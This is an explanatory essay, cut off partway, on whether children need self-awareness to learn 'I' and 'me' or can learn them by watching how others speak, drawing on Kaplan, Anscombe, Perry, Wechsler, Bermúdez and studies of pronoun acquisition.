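# Does learning to say "I" and "me" require self-awareness, or is observing other speakers enough?

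## How "I" works and what is in dispute

First-person pronouns are the words speakers use for themselves, such as "I", "me" and "my" in English and their counterparts in other spoken and signed languages. Children usually begin to say them in their second year and use them much as adults do by about age three. They are odd words to learn because "I" refers to a different person depending on who says it, whereas a child can attach "Mommy" to one person and be right nearly every time.

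Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what a learner needs to use words like "I" correctly. Some hold that the learner must already be self-aware, since "I" expresses that awareness. Others hold that watching people talk to one another is enough to learn the rule. Researchers have looked for evidence in children, apes and artificial neural networks.

### Whom "I" picks out

Suppose a mother, a father and their daughter Lily are at breakfast, and four sentences pass between them.

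| Speaker and addressee | Sentence | "I", "me", "my" | "you", "your" | "Lily" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother to Lily | "I have your cup." | mother | Lily | – |
| Father to mother | "You gave me Lily's spoon." | father | mother | Lily |
| Lily to father | "You have my spoon." | Lily | father | – |
| Mother to father | "I think Lily wants you to give it back." | mother | father | Lily |

The name refers to the same girl whoever is talking, while "I" and "you" each refer to all three people in turn within four sentences. This is shifting reference, meaning that whom the words refer to changes as the speaker and addressee change. *2-year-olds' comprehension of personal pronouns*, by Moyer, Harrigan and colleagues, remarks that a learner who attended only to the people, and not to their roles in the conversation, might well conclude that a pronoun has no rule of reference at all.

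Each word keeps the same speech role, meaning a person's part in the exchange as speaker, addressee or neither. Every entry in the "I" column is the person speaking, and every entry in the "you" column is the person spoken to. This gives the speaker rule, that "I" refers to whoever is using it, and a matching rule that "you" refers to whoever the speaker is addressing.

The standard philosophical account of such words comes from David Kaplan, in *Demonstratives*, a work of 1977 that reached print in 1989. Kaplan divides the meaning of "I" in two. One part, which he calls character, is the fixed rule: "I" refers to the speaker or writer. The other, which he calls content, is what the rule delivers on a given occasion, and for "I" that is simply a person. Kaplan represents the two as functions:

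Character: contexts → contents

Content: circumstances → extensions

A context is an occasion of use, with a speaker, a time and a place. A circumstance is a real or imagined situation against which we check whether what the speaker said is true. An extension is what matters for truth, which is an individual for a pronoun and either true or false for a whole sentence. The character of "I" maps each context to its speaker, so it gives the mother for the first row of the table and the father for the second.

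The division explains how two people can use the same sentence to say different things. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals*, Mary and John both say "I am a philosopher", and Mary may be right while John is wrong. The division also explains how two people can say the same thing in different words. If the father had answered Lily with "I have your spoon", he would have made the same claim as she did.

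One applies the rule once, to the utterance, and "I" then refers to the same person even in imagined situations. If the mother says "I might have stayed in bed", she invites her listeners to imagine a morning when she said nothing. "I" still refers to her in that imagined morning, even though she isn't speaking in it.

Kaplan takes character to be what a competent speaker knows. If he is right, learning "I" means learning a function from conversations to people that is defined by a role, not by awareness. *The Learning of First and Second Person Pronouns in English* (Oshima-Takane, 1999) bases a theory of how children learn these words on Kaplan's account. Kaplan adds that the reference is automatic, so a man who believes he is someone else still refers to himself when he says "I". The only intention that matters, Kaplan says in a footnote, is that the speaker use the sound as the English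 pronoun and not, say, as a nickname for somebody called Irving. Adults are assumed to meet this condition, but it is fair to ask whether an eighteen-month-old does.

The linguist Stephen Wechsler disputes that the speaker rule gives the meaning of "I". In *What 'you' and 'I' mean to each other* (2010), he argues that the word marks self-ascription by the speaker, meaning that the speaker attributes something to himself while thinking of himself as himself. Listeners then infer whom he means by working out what he must be thinking. Wechsler argues that "you" likewise marks self-ascription by the addressee. His clearest example is a teacher who tells a class, "Write your name at the top of the page." If "your" merely referred to an addressee, a pupil named Tommy could obey by writing "Mary", the name of another pupil being addressed, but no child takes the instruction that way.

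His other main evidence is about plurals. Surveys of around 500 languages have found no plural "you" that is restricted to the people addressed; it can always include their absent friends or colleagues too. If "you" just meant "addressee", we would expect its plural to mean "addressees" in at least one language, as the plural of "dog" means dogs.

Wechsler grants that the standard theory could handle the classroom case with an extra assumption. But whenever a single speaker says "I", the word refers to the same person on both accounts. A child therefore could not tell the accounts apart by noting who "I" refers to, and neither can a researcher who records only whether the child got the right person. The accounts differ in what the speaker has to think, and on Wechsler's, fairly rich self-awareness is part of the word's meaning from the start.

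### What "self-awareness" can mean

"Self-awareness" covers several abilities, some far more demanding than others. The least demanding is nonconceptual self-awareness, which is awareness of one's own body, position or actions and needs neither language nor any idea of a self. Sensations from muscles and joints, for example, carry information only about one's own limbs. The psychologist James Gibson argued, in work summarised by the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, that seeing the world also always involves picking up something about oneself. When a creature moves forward, for instance, the scene appears to stream outward from the point it is heading towards.

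Mirror self-recognition is a specific, testable skill. In 1970, Gordon Gallup put red marks on the faces of anaesthetised chimpanzees, in places they could see only in a mirror. When they later saw their reflections, they touched the marks. Human infants typically begin to use mirrors this way between 18 and 24 months. It is unsettled how much self-awareness this skill involves. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, passing the test shows that a child can match her reflection to her own body, but leaves open whether she is aware of herself as a subject with her own perspective on the world.

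A self-concept is the ability to think of oneself as oneself, and as one person among others. John Locke defined a person in similar terms, as a thinking being that can "consider it self as it self" at different times and places. Someone with a self-concept can wonder whether she is taller than her brother, or what she will be doing next year.

Knowing self-reference is narrower than having a self-concept. It is a feature of a particular act of referring, in which a person refers to herself and knows that she is doing so. Someone with a self-concept can still lack this knowledge, as in a story by the philosopher John Perry that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017) retells. Perry followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had a self-concept all along, but while he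 was looking for "the shopper with the torn sack" he was thinking about himself without knowing it. He stopped and looked in his own cart only when he could think "I am making a mess".

Many philosophers conclude from Perry's case that action depends on a special kind of "I" thought that no name or description can replace. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever disagree. They think the case only shows that, in explanations of action generally, replacing one term with another can spoil the explanation even when both refer to the same person. This dispute is about whether "I" is unique. Both sides can accept that Perry learned something when he stopped, and what he learned is enough to distinguish knowingly referring to oneself from doing so unknowingly.

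### What "correct use" can mean

The idea of using "I" correctly is similarly loose. In its weakest sense, it means producing the right word in the right situation, as a toddler does when she says "I do it" while reaching for a zip. But she may have learned the phrase whole, so that "I" is no more a separate word to her than "good" is in "goodbye". Moyer and colleagues note that many early examples are of this sort, such as "I wanna" and "I do it".

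Understanding "I" when others say it is a different achievement from saying it. When somebody else says "I", the word never refers to the child who hears it. A child can therefore understand others' use of "I" perfectly without ever using the word to think about herself, as long as she keeps track of who is talking.

The most demanding sense is knowing self-reference, in which the child says "I" and knows that she is referring to herself. Kaplan's deluded man meets this standard because he knows he is talking about himself, even though he is wrong about his name and history. It is harder to say whether the toddler with the zip meets it, since her words would be the same either way.

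A child who doesn't yet say "I" may still refer to herself. Caët and Morgenstern (2015), in *First and second person pronouns in two mother-child dyads*, studied monthly recordings of two French girls, Madeleine and Anaé, from the age of 18 months to three years and three months. Both girls at first referred to themselves mostly with a bare verb or a filler syllable in place of "je" ("I"), and sometimes with their own names. Even at two and a half, Madeleine could ask for a slice of bread and chocolate using "veux" ("want") without a subject, and her mother understood her.

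### When children learn the words

English-speaking children produce their first pronouns at around 15 to 18 months, according to Moyer and colleagues' summary of earlier work. *Are palm reversals the pronoun reversals of sign language?* (2022) similarly gives about 18 months for the first forms of "I", "me" and "you". Some children call themselves "you" for a period. By three, children have generally mastered the whole set in ordinary conversation, but this mastery is limited. In *The acquisition of personal pronouns' comprehension and production in French-speaking children*, Xavier, Villières and colleagues (2025) showed comic strips to 110 children aged 6 to 13 and asked them which character would say a sentence such as "He's taking a picture of me". Scores were still rising after the age of eight.

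The order of events between those ages is less certain. In most studies, children produce "I" before "you", and "you" before or at the same time as "he" and "she". The French girls fit this pattern, as both used "je" ("I") before "tu" ("you"). Madeleine was mixing standard and non-standard forms to refer to herself at 25 months, and Anaé used mostly standard ones from 29 months.

Studies disagree about the order in which children come to understand personal pronouns. Several older studies found that children understand "you" first, then "I", then "he" and "she". In one, Rosalind Charney hid a toy under a photograph of the child, the mother or the experimenter and gave a clue such as "It's under my picture". The girls she tested, most of them under two and a half, found "your" easier than "my" when someone was speaking to them. When they overheard the clue, she found no reliable difference.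 In *The acquisition of personal pronouns in French-speaking and English-speaking children*, Girouard, Ricard and Décarie (1997) tested 24 children every two months from the age of 18 months. As Xavier and colleagues report the results, these children instead understood all three persons at about the same time, at 21 to 22 months. They began to say "I" at about 26 months and the other pronouns at about 29.

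Older studies suggest that children say "I" before they understand it from other people, which leaves unclear how they learned it. The linguist Shulamuth Chiat objected that children could use "I" correctly only if they already understood how other speakers use it. One reply is that the early "I" is part of a fixed phrase and so does not count as real use of the pronoun.

Wechsler offers another explanation. To say "I" or understand "you", a child need only attribute something to herself. To understand "I" or say "you", she must work out what someone else is thinking, which takes theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. Since that ability develops slowly, children should say "I" and understand "you" early, and understand "I" and say "you" late. The older studies found this pattern.

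Children seem to understand "I" too early for Wechsler's account. He dates a developed theory of mind to about three and a half or four, when children reliably predict that a person with an out-of-date belief will act on it. But Girouard and colleagues report that children understand "I" before the age of two.

Moyer and colleagues tested 43 children aged 25 to 35 months with a more natural version of Charney's game. Each person in the room had a box, and one experimenter hid a block and told the child "It's in your box" or "It's in my box". On other trials, a second experimenter interrupted and gave the clue to the first, so the child only overheard it. In both conditions the children mostly went to the right box for "I" and for "you". The researchers conclude that children have mastered both words by 25 months, but results pooled across almost a year of ages can't establish that. Still,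 all the children were younger than three. Wechsler could answer that some simpler grasp of other minds is enough, and he notes that many psychologists now regard the false-belief test as one milestone among several. But he could then predict much less about when "I" should be hard.

### The two answers

According to one answer, self-awareness has to come first. To follow the speaker rule in her own speech, a child must recognise that she herself is the one speaking, and that is already the kind of thought "I" expresses. So the word cannot be the source of her self-awareness, though it gives her a new way to express it.

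The other view is that observation is enough. A child who watches several people talk can notice that "I" refers to whoever is speaking and "you" to whoever is being spoken to, and follow the same pattern when she speaks. She may or may not have a self-concept by then, but following the rule does not require one.

The two answers may be partly compatible, depending on what counts as correct use. If it means understanding "I" when other people say it, the word always refers to someone else, and a self-concept seems unnecessary, unless Wechsler is right that listeners must reconstruct the speaker's thought about himself. If it means knowingly referring to oneself, the first answer is true almost by definition, since nobody can do that without being self-aware. It is still an open question whether that awareness exists before the child learns the word or arrives with it.

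The answer depends just as much on the kind of self-awareness. If perceiving one's own movements counts, any child who can reach for a spoon has self-awareness before she has pronouns, and those who think observation is enough have no reason to object. Mirror self-recognition appears at 18 to 24 months, close to the first pronouns, so typical ages alone cannot show which depends on which. The substantive dispute is whether a child needs a self-concept, the ability to think of herself as herself and as one person among others, before she can say "I" because she is the speaker, rather than because she has learned to say "I do it" when reaching for a zip.

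## The argument that self-awareness must come first

Suppose Lily has worked out, by listening at breakfast, that "I" refers to whoever is speaking. To use the word herself she needs one more piece of information, namely that she is the one speaking now. Philosophers who put self-awareness first build their case on this extra piece of information:

1. "I" refers to whoever is using it.
2. To apply this rule in her own speech, a learner must recognise that she herself is the one speaking.
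3. That recognition is a first-person thought, which she would naturally express as "I am speaking". No thought about her under a name or description can replace it.
4. Only a creature that is already aware of itself can have first-person thoughts.
5. So a learner must be self-aware before she can use "I" by applying the rule, and learning the word cannot be what makes her self-aware.

The claim about names and descriptions has the best-known support, which comes from stories about people who think about themselves without knowing it.

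### Why no name or description will do

In the 1960s the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda pointed out that a sentence such as "Jane believes that she is in danger" has two meanings. Jane may be watching a woman in danger on a security screen without realising that she is that woman, or she may believe what she would express by saying "I am in danger". Castañeda wrote "she*" for the second meaning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Ordinary English can use "she herself".

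Anscombe (1975), in *The First Person*, uses this distinction to criticise the obvious definition of "I" as the word each person uses to speak of himself. Suppose John Smith talks about a "John Horatio Auberon Smith" named in a will, not realising that this is his own full name. He is speaking of himself without knowing it. If "himself" has its ordinary meaning, the definition covers what Smith is already doing and so leaves out what is special about "I". If it means "he himself", we can explain it only by saying that Smith must think "I am that man", which uses the word we are trying to define. It doesn't help to add that he must speak of himself knowingly and intentionally, because Smith already speaks knowingly and intentionally of a man who is in fact himself.

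John Perry's supermarket story extends the point from speech to action. Perry checked his own cart only when he could think "I am making a mess". Wechsler quotes the original passage and tests substitutes for "I". "John Perry is making a mess" would stop Perry only if he also believed that he was John Perry. "He is making a mess", said while pointing at a shopper in a mirror, would stop him only if he recognised the reflection as his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds another substitute, "the oldest philosopher in the shop". Perry could accept that this person was making a mess and still not check his cart, because he wrongly believed that the older philosopher W. V. Quine was at the deli counter.

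The examples all have the same structure. If *a* is any name or description that fits Perry, he can believe "*a* is making a mess" and keep pushing his cart, as long as he doesn't believe "I am *a*". Learning more facts about *a* only gives him a longer description, which he can also fail to connect with himself.

Anderson and Perlis argue in *The roots of self-awareness* that all self-knowledge reached by identifying oneself rests on a grasp of oneself that involves no identification. A man who sees a bearded fellow in a mirror may notice the fellow's checked shirt and still not realise who it is, even though he can match descriptions to people perfectly well. To get from "the bearded fellow is making a mess" to "I am making a mess", he needs the belief "I am the bearded fellow", which already contains "I".

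Castañeda's best-known example is about memory loss, and it has changed in the retelling. Perry (2023), in *On Knowing Who I Am*, quotes the 1968 version. A man called Quintus arrives unconscious at a military tent and wakes with amnesia. Over the following months he becomes a war hero, then gets lost in combat and forgets his whole time in the military. Perry finds this order of events puzzling and, in his own version, puts the heroism before the amnesia. In Perry's (2007) *"Borges and I" and "I"*, the soldier later studies history and writes a thesis about the missing hero without knowing that it is his own biography. In either order, he could become the world's leading authority on the hero without ever thinking "I am he".

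The argument about learning needs only the claim that someone can know a good deal about a person without realising that the person is herself. It does not depend on Castañeda's claim that reports of first-person thoughts cannot be reduced to reports of other kinds, which Boër and Lycan (1980) attack in *Who, Me?*. Nor does it require "I" to have a special tie to action, which Cappelen and Dever, as we saw, deny.

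The claim holds for speakers as well as shoppers. Imagine that Lily hears a recording of a girl saying "I want juice" and doesn't recognise her own voice. She knows that "I" refers to whoever says it, and so that here it refers to the girl on the recording, but she doesn't realise that she is that girl.

### Does a child have to recognise that she is speaking?

But recordings are a special case. When Lily asks for juice, she doesn't first notice that somebody is speaking and then work out who it is. Anscombe makes this point about adults: "you do not find out what is saying 'I'".

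A defender of the argument can say that this supports it. If Lily never has to identify the speaker, her knowledge that she is speaking is first-personal from the start, which is the kind of prior grasp that Anderson and Perlis describe. A critic can reply that Lily doesn't recognize herself as the speaker at all. She wants juice, she talks, and she has a habit of putting "I" before "want" when she is the one who wants something. The habit would produce the right word every time without her ever thinking "I am the speaker". Children add "-s" to form plurals without thinking "this is a case of more than one", and they may follow the speaker rule in the same way.

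I think the critic is right about what the argument proves. The stories about Smith and Perry show why anyone who *reasons* from the speaker rule to her own case needs a first-person premise, but they don't show that children reason this way.

It is also unclear how much self-awareness a first-person thought requires. Every character in these stories is an adult with a self-concept, so we cannot learn from them whether a creature without one could have such thoughts. Perry's own view requires little self-awareness. In his 2023 paper he says he never meant to claim that words like "I" are essential to thought and action. He credits even newborns with what he calls primitive self-knowledge. This consists of what a creature learns by methods that normally inform it about itself, and its know-how for acting on itself. Feeling hungry is one such method. Sight is another, because a creature that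 sees a thing also learns its own relation to that thing. A newborn that sees a nipple in front of it and sucks has this knowledge, as does a hen that sees a kernel of corn, walks forward and pecks. Perry extends the idea even to snails.

The amnesiac soldier also has primitive self-knowledge. When a nurse brings him food, he can say "Good, I am hungry" and knows to put the food in his own mouth, although he doesn't know his own name. If the argument's conclusion is only that a child needs primitive self-knowledge before she can say "I", both sides can accept it. Perry's examples don't show that this knowledge is not enough, so they don't show that she needs a self-concept.

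### Bermúdez's two circles

In *The Paradox of Self-Consciousness* (1998), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez tries to explain where self-awareness comes from if it does not come from learning "I". He argues that a popular way of thinking about thought and language makes this problem insoluble. In a review of the book, Brook (2000) adapts one of its examples. A person with the initials AB might think "AB is about to be attacked by a poisonous spider" or "I am about to be attacked by a poisonous spider". AB could have the first thought calmly if he had forgotten that he was AB. Thoughts like the second are "I"-thoughts, and nobody can have one without knowing that he is thinking about himself.

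Bermúdez's problem is that two claims together produce two circularities. The first claim is that mastering the word "I" requires the ability to think "I"-thoughts, which is roughly the conclusion of the argument from the speaker rule. The second, which he calls the Thought-Language Principle, is that we can explain the ability to think a certain kind of thought only by explaining the ability to put such thoughts into words.

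In the circle of explanation, theorists must appeal to "I"-thoughts to explain how people use "I", and to the use of "I" to explain "I"-thoughts.

In the circle of acquisition, a child needs "I"-thoughts to learn the word "I" and needs the word to have "I"-thoughts, so she can never acquire either. Under Bermúdez's Acquisition Constraint, if people have some ability, there must be an explanation of how a normal human being could come to have it in the normal course of development. An account that makes the first-person concept unlearnable must therefore be wrong, however well it describes adults.

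Children can learn two concepts together even if each has to be explained in terms of the other. A dictionary may define "buy" by "sell" and "sell" by "buy", which is useless to someone who knows neither word, but children learn both by watching what happens in shops. The same might be true of "I" and "I"-thoughts if a child acquires a little of each at a time. Circularity prevents her from learning them only if she must have the whole of one ability before she can begin on the other.

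Brook doubts that this is strictly a paradox, since it contains no contradiction, but he thinks the tension is serious. In his review of *The Paradox of Self-Consciousness*, Tim Crane says that one view explains thought by language, the other explains talk about oneself by thought about oneself, and neither is obviously true. He concludes that Bermúdez has found "a difference of philosophical opinion, not a paradox". Bermúdez himself rejects the Thought-Language Principle and explains "I"-thoughts as built up from simpler kinds of self-awareness that need no language.

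Crane also describes a speaker who has no word for "I" and refers to himself only as "Dances With Wolves". If this man feels a pain, it makes little sense for him to wonder "Someone is in pain, but is it Dances With Wolves?", just as it makes little sense for us to wonder whether a pain we feel is ours. He uses a name to express the kind of thought we express with "I". Anscombe imagines a whole language in which people use their own names this way, and remarks that children sometimes do this. So a girl may start having such thoughts before she moves from "Lily do it" to "I do it", or only afterwards.

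Crane and Brook are right that nobody has to accept both claims, but their criticism does not refute the Acquisition Constraint. Anyone who says that a child needs a self-concept before she can learn "I" has to explain how she gets one without the word. The constraint applies equally to those who think observation is enough, because they have to explain how a child gets from hearing other people call themselves "I" to calling herself "I".

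More recently, in *Self, inner speech, rationality and explanation*, Bermúdez (2026) splits the mastery of "I" into parts that differ in how much self-awareness they involve. He says that understanding the word in general means knowing the speaker rule. Understanding a particular use of it also takes a practical ability to locate oneself, by fitting one's own view of the surroundings onto a map of the world that is not drawn from anyone's viewpoint. If he is right, applying the rule requires a sense of where one is among other things, which is more than the hen needs but much more specific than "self-awareness".

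His account also bears on whether listening could teach a child what "I" means. In 1918 the logician Gottlob Frege discussed a Dr Lauben who thinks that he has been wounded. Frege suggested that Lauben is probably thinking of himself in a way that nobody else can think of him, so only he can grasp the thought. To tell others, he must use "I" in a sense they can share, such as "he who is speaking to you now". If this is right, a child who listens to other people can learn only the shared sense, and must supply the private one herself. Bermúdez argues instead that "I" in one person's mouth and "you" in another's can express the same thought. When Lily's father says "You have my spoon" and she answers "I don't", she is denying exactly what he said. On this view, adults who call Lily "you" are expressing thoughts that she could express with "I", though she still has to discover that "I" is the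 word to use.

### Self-awareness as part of the meaning

Wechsler also connects "I" with "you", but he writes self-awareness into the meaning of both words. In his theory, each person has mental files, or notions, of the people she knows about. She may have two files on one person without realising it, as Perry did with "the shopper with the torn sack" and himself. One file, the self-notion, is special because it can't turn out to be about anybody else. In Wechsler's notation, for any person *x*:

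ContentOf(*x*'s self-notion) = *x*

A speaker who says "I" must be thinking of herself through her self-notion, and an addressee who hears "you" must think of himself through his. Wechsler shows why this is necessary by adding a second shopper to Perry's story, who has seen the sugar spilling and wants Perry to stop. She can't rely on "John Perry is making a mess", which works only if Perry knows that he is John Perry, but "You are making a mess" works even if he has forgotten who he is.

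Suppose Mary says "I like you" to Paula. The meaning of each pronoun doesn't directly tell the other party who it refers to, so she has to work that out.

| | "I" | "you" |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, the speaker | uses her self-notion | works out how Paula will take it |
| Paula, the addressee | works out whom Mary has in mind | uses her self-notion |

To understand "I", Paula reasons that Mary, as the speaker, must be using her self-notion, which can only be about Mary. Paula then uses her own file on Mary. In Wechsler's view, this mind-reading makes "I" harder to understand than to say, and "you" harder to say than to understand.

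The theory also suggests why some children call themselves "you". When a child's parents call her "you", she correctly takes the word to be about herself. But she needs some grasp of what a listener will think to realize that when she says "you", he will connect the word with his own self-notion and not hers. Until she has that grasp, she may think "you" is a good word for herself.

Wechsler reports that autistic children use "you" for themselves and "I" for other people. He attributes both errors to difficulty understanding other minds, but his theory clearly explains only the first. If saying "I" takes only a self-notion, a child should never use it for her mother.

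He also cites a 1984 study in which Loveland followed two-year-olds and concluded that their use of pronouns improves at about the time they learn that points of view can differ. He argues that the plain speaker rule gives no reason to expect this, because a child can apply it to someone else's "I" just by knowing who is talking. But the viewpoints in Loveland's study were spatial, and knowing that Daddy can't see the back of the box is very different from working out that Daddy is thinking of himself as himself.

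A more serious difficulty is that Wechsler explains why "I" is easy to say once a child knows the word, but not how she comes to know it. Every "I" she hears refers to somebody else. On his theory, she can't interpret it properly until she can reconstruct other people's thoughts about themselves, which he says she can do only after she has begun to say "I". This is the old objection that Chiat credits to Charney, and Bermúdez's Acquisition Constraint strengthens it.

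Wechsler could say that children start with fixed phrases such as "I do it". In a footnote he says it doesn't matter to his theory whether "I" is a separate word in these phrases, so long as the phrase expresses self-reference. But the two sides disagree about whether a toddler's "I do it" expresses a thought about herself or is just a noise that gets adults to let her do something on her own.

### Anscombe's "A"-users

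If correct use of "I" requires self-awareness, nobody without self-awareness could use a word by the same rule. Anscombe imagined a society whose members seem to do so. Everyone in it has two names. One is a letter from "B" to "Z", printed on the chest and back, where its bearer can't see it. The other, stamped on the inside of the wrist, is "A" for everybody. People use the chest and back letters to report what others do. They use "A" to report their own actions, based on observation, inference and what others tell them. If B hears someone say "B left the gate open", he may conclude "A left the gate open". For readers who find these people too inhuman, Anscombe suggests machines that carry the same marks and turn the images from their scanners into reports.

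"A" obeys the speaker rule. When B says "A is eating", the truth of his report depends on whether B is eating, and when C says it, on whether C is. But B need not think of A as himself. He may think of A only as a person whose hands and feet he often sees and whose face he sees only in mirrors. Anscombe says that such people "perhaps have no self-consciousness", using the usual philosophical term for awareness of oneself as oneself. The "perhaps" is right, because her description doesn't require them to be self-aware but doesn't rule it out either.

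Anscombe takes the story to show that "A" doesn't mean what "I" means, though it could also be taken to show that someone can use a first-person pronoun correctly without self-awareness. Her main evidence is that an "A"-user can make a mistake that an "I"-user can't. B might see the letter on someone else's wrist, take that person for A and report that A is waving. A bishop, Anscombe says, may take a lady's knee for his own, but "could he take the lady herself to be himself?"

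She also imagines floating in a tank of tepid water, unable to see, speak, feel her body or touch one part of it with another. She could still think, "I won't let this happen again!" An "A"-user in the tank would see nobody to call "A".

Anscombe concludes from such cases that "I" doesn't refer to anything. If it did, she argues, it would have to refer to something guaranteed to be present whenever one thinks, even in the tank, and only an immaterial soul would qualify. Few philosophers have accepted this conclusion. Gareth Evans replied that "I" might work like "here", which we can use without first picking out a place. Garrett (1994), in *Anscombe and the First Person*, agrees with her that the speaker rule can't explain why judgements with "I" express self-consciousness, but he keeps the rule as an indispensable part of the explanation. This seems the better response. The "A"-users show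 that the rule doesn't fully explain "I", but it can still correctly specify whom the word refers to.

If we apply the story to children, the answer depends on what counts as correct use of "I". "A"-users mostly pick out the right person, so if that is enough, correct use requires no self-concept. But if speakers must also know they are referring to themselves, "A"-users fail, because B can say "A left the gate open" without knowing that he himself did it. A researcher who only counts how often a child's "I" refers to the right person could not tell whether the child is using it as "I" or as "A".

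Anscombe insists that the difference self-awareness makes is not a private experience and that onlookers would soon notice it. She takes her example from a letter that the psychologist William James printed. A man nicknamed Baldy fell out of a carriage. When his friends pulled up, he asked whether anyone had fallen out. They told him that Baldy had, and he said, "Did Baldy fall out? Poor Baldy!" In her view, his lapse in self-awareness showed in the fact that he knew a fall had happened but was trying to find out who had fallen. His use of his own name did not show it, since in some languages everyone might do that.

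Toddlers don't seem to be like Baldy or the "A"-users. A girl who says "I do it" and reaches for the zip hasn't learned who will do it by watching her hands. But the self-awareness that she has and they lack may be fairly modest. Anscombe's main examples of "I"-thoughts are about posture, movement and action, such as "I am standing" and "I jumped", which people know without observing themselves. She calls such thoughts reflective, so merely feeling one's limbs might not count. She also calls them "subjectless", meaning that the thinker doesn't first pick out a person and then attach the standing or jumping to that person. This doesn't seem to require the idea of oneself as one person among others. Her story is therefore good evidence that "I" involves some self-awareness, but much weaker evidence that it involves a self-concept.

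Anderson and Perlis use the example of a robot, JP-B4, to separate the word "I" from self-awareness in another way. JP-B4 stores facts in a database and has a rule that sends leaking robots for repair. At first its repair routine is to find the leaking robot, grab it and tow it to the shop. If the database contains "I am leaking oil", JP-B4 looks for a robot called "I" and reports that it can't find one. The designers then add an exception that makes the machine drive to the shop if the leaking robot is "JP-B4". They also give it a language system that follows the speaker rule, so it uses "I" to announce facts stored under "JP-B4" and stores other speakers' "I" statements under those speakers' names. The robot now uses "I" correctly, but the symbol that gets it to the repair shop is "JP-B4". Anderson and Perlis conclude that a symbol stands for oneself because of its connection to one's actions,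 and that the word used in speech is a separate matter.

Suppose we take their example further by deleting the exception from the repair routine and leaving the language system in place. The robot will still say "I am leaking oil" at the right moments and understand "I" when others say it, but it will then set off to find JP-B4. It is in the same position as Perry in the supermarket, except that Perry could not yet say "I am making a mess" and the robot can say its sentence. So a system can follow the speaker rule, both in speaking and in listening, without having what Perry gained when he stopped searching. As with Baldy, we would have to watch what the system does next to learn whether it has this.

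Even if using "I" in the full sense requires self-consciousness, self-consciousness need not come first. Nobody can play chess without knowing how the pieces move, but most people learn the moves by starting to play. Anscombe, whose example ties the word most closely to self-consciousness, seems to have thought that the two develop together. She writes that she probably learned to have "I"-thoughts by learning to say what she had done and was doing. She calls this "an amazing feat of imitation" but does not explain how the imitation works.

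## The argument that watching other speakers is enough

The psychologist Oshima-Takane has built on Kaplan's speaker rule to try to explain how children manage the imitation that Anscombe found so amazing. Lily can't copy "I" and "you" the way she copies "cup". If she calls people what her parents call them, she will call herself "you" and her mother "I". On Oshima-Takane's account, she needs to hear people talking to each other as well as to her. Moyer and colleagues trace the idea to John Macnamara, who noticed in 1982 that a child who attended only to speech addressed to her would probably conclude that "you" always means her.

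### From single cases to a rule

Oshima-Takane, Takane and Takane (1998), in *Learning of First, Second, and Third Person Pronouns*, assume that a child learns pronouns in two steps. She first works out whom a pronoun refers to each time she hears it. She then infers a rule from these cases.

As a first step, Lily can work out who a speaker is referring to before she knows what the pronouns mean. If Lily's mother holds out a hand and says "Give me the spoon", Lily can see who wants the spoon. If her father holds up Lily's cup, looks at her and asks "Is this your cup?", she can tell that he is asking about her.

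The second step is slower. Children sometimes guess what a noun means after hearing it once or twice, but a single use of "you" is compatible with many rules. Which rule a child settles on depends on the cases she hears and, among other things, her prior knowledge and the limits of her attention and memory. Hearing one pronoun applied to different people helps, because it shows that the word isn't a name. When she also hears different pronouns applied to one person, she has to look for something besides the person's identity that determines which word to use, and speech role fits the cases she has heard.

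Speech addressed to Lily gives her little evidence of this sort. Suppose she considers a reversed rule, under which "you" refers to Lily and "me" refers to anyone else. The table compares this rule with the speaker rule and the matching rule for "you".

| What Lily hears | Whom the word picks out | Reversed rule | Speaker rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother to Lily: "me" | mother | fits | fits |
| Mother to Lily: "you" | Lily | fits | fits |
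| Father to Lily: "me" | father | fits | fits |
| Father to Lily: "you" | Lily | fits | fits |
| Mother to father: "me" | mother | fits | fits |
| Mother to father: "you" | father | fails | fits |
| Father to mother: "you" | mother | fails | fits |

Both rules fit everything Lily hears as long as her parents speak only to her. The reversed rule is also easier, since she can apply it without noticing who is talking to whom. If she adopts it, she will get her own pronouns backwards even though she uses each word for the same people her parents do.

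The reversed rule fails only when Lily's parents call each other "you". An overheard "me" still fits the rule, because it refers to somebody other than Lily. In principle, one overheard "you" could refute the rule, but a real child might miss it or misjudge whom the speaker meant, so she probably needs to hear many.

Lily could still make another mistake after overhearing "me" and "you". In every row of the table, "you" refers to someone who is not speaking, so she might conclude that it refers to anyone who is not speaking, including bystanders. To correct this, she needs to hear what people call bystanders. If her mother tells her father "She spilt it", Lily isn't speaking, but her mother calls her "she", not "you". Oshima-Takane and her co-authors therefore argue that a child needs "he" and "she" to get "you" exactly right. They cite a 1983 study by R. Brener, which found that children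 who had not yet learned the third-person pronouns also used "you" for people nobody was addressing.

### Why "I" should be easier than "you"

If Lily's mother, father and grandmother all talk to her, she hears "I" used for three people and "you" used only for herself, so she can discover that "I" is not a name just from speech addressed to her. Evans and Demuth (2011), in *Individual differences in pronoun reversal*, say that the meaning of "I" should be more or less clear to any child who talks with more than one person. Third-person pronouns also help. When her father tells her "She's tired" about her mother, Lily learns that her mother is "I" only when her mother is talking.

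Extra speakers don't help a child learn "you". If twenty relatives at breakfast all spoke to Lily, every "you" would still refer to her.

Children's mistakes fit this difference. Evans and Demuth report that in most pronoun reversals a child calls herself "you" rather than calling somebody else "I". How often children hear each word can't be the reason, since adults talking to children say "you" more often than "I". Moyer and colleagues cite a count of the subjects in 2,500 such utterances, in which "you" appeared 2,408 times and "I" 1,248 times.

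The older finding that children understand "you" before "I" is weaker evidence against this argument than it seems. In those tests the experimenter spoke to the child, so a child who reverses the pronouns can still answer correctly. A girl who thinks "you" is her name will go to her own box when she hears "It's in your box". So will a girl who doesn't understand the clue but likes her own box best. Moyer and colleagues noticed such a preference in their pilot trials, when they gave the clue only once, before the child could see the boxes.

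An overheard clue is a better test, because a child with the reversed rule should go to her own box and be wrong. The two-year-olds in the main experiment by Moyer and colleagues mostly passed this test, so most of them had given up the reversed rule if they had ever held it.

Wechsler instead explains the early understanding of "you" by saying that an addressee only has to think of herself. The two accounts disagree about what a child can learn from other people's conversations. Wechsler holds that an eavesdropper interprets "you" by working out how the addressee will take it, so a child with little grasp of other minds should find overheard pronouns hard to use. On Oshima-Takane's account, the child only has to see whom the speaker means.

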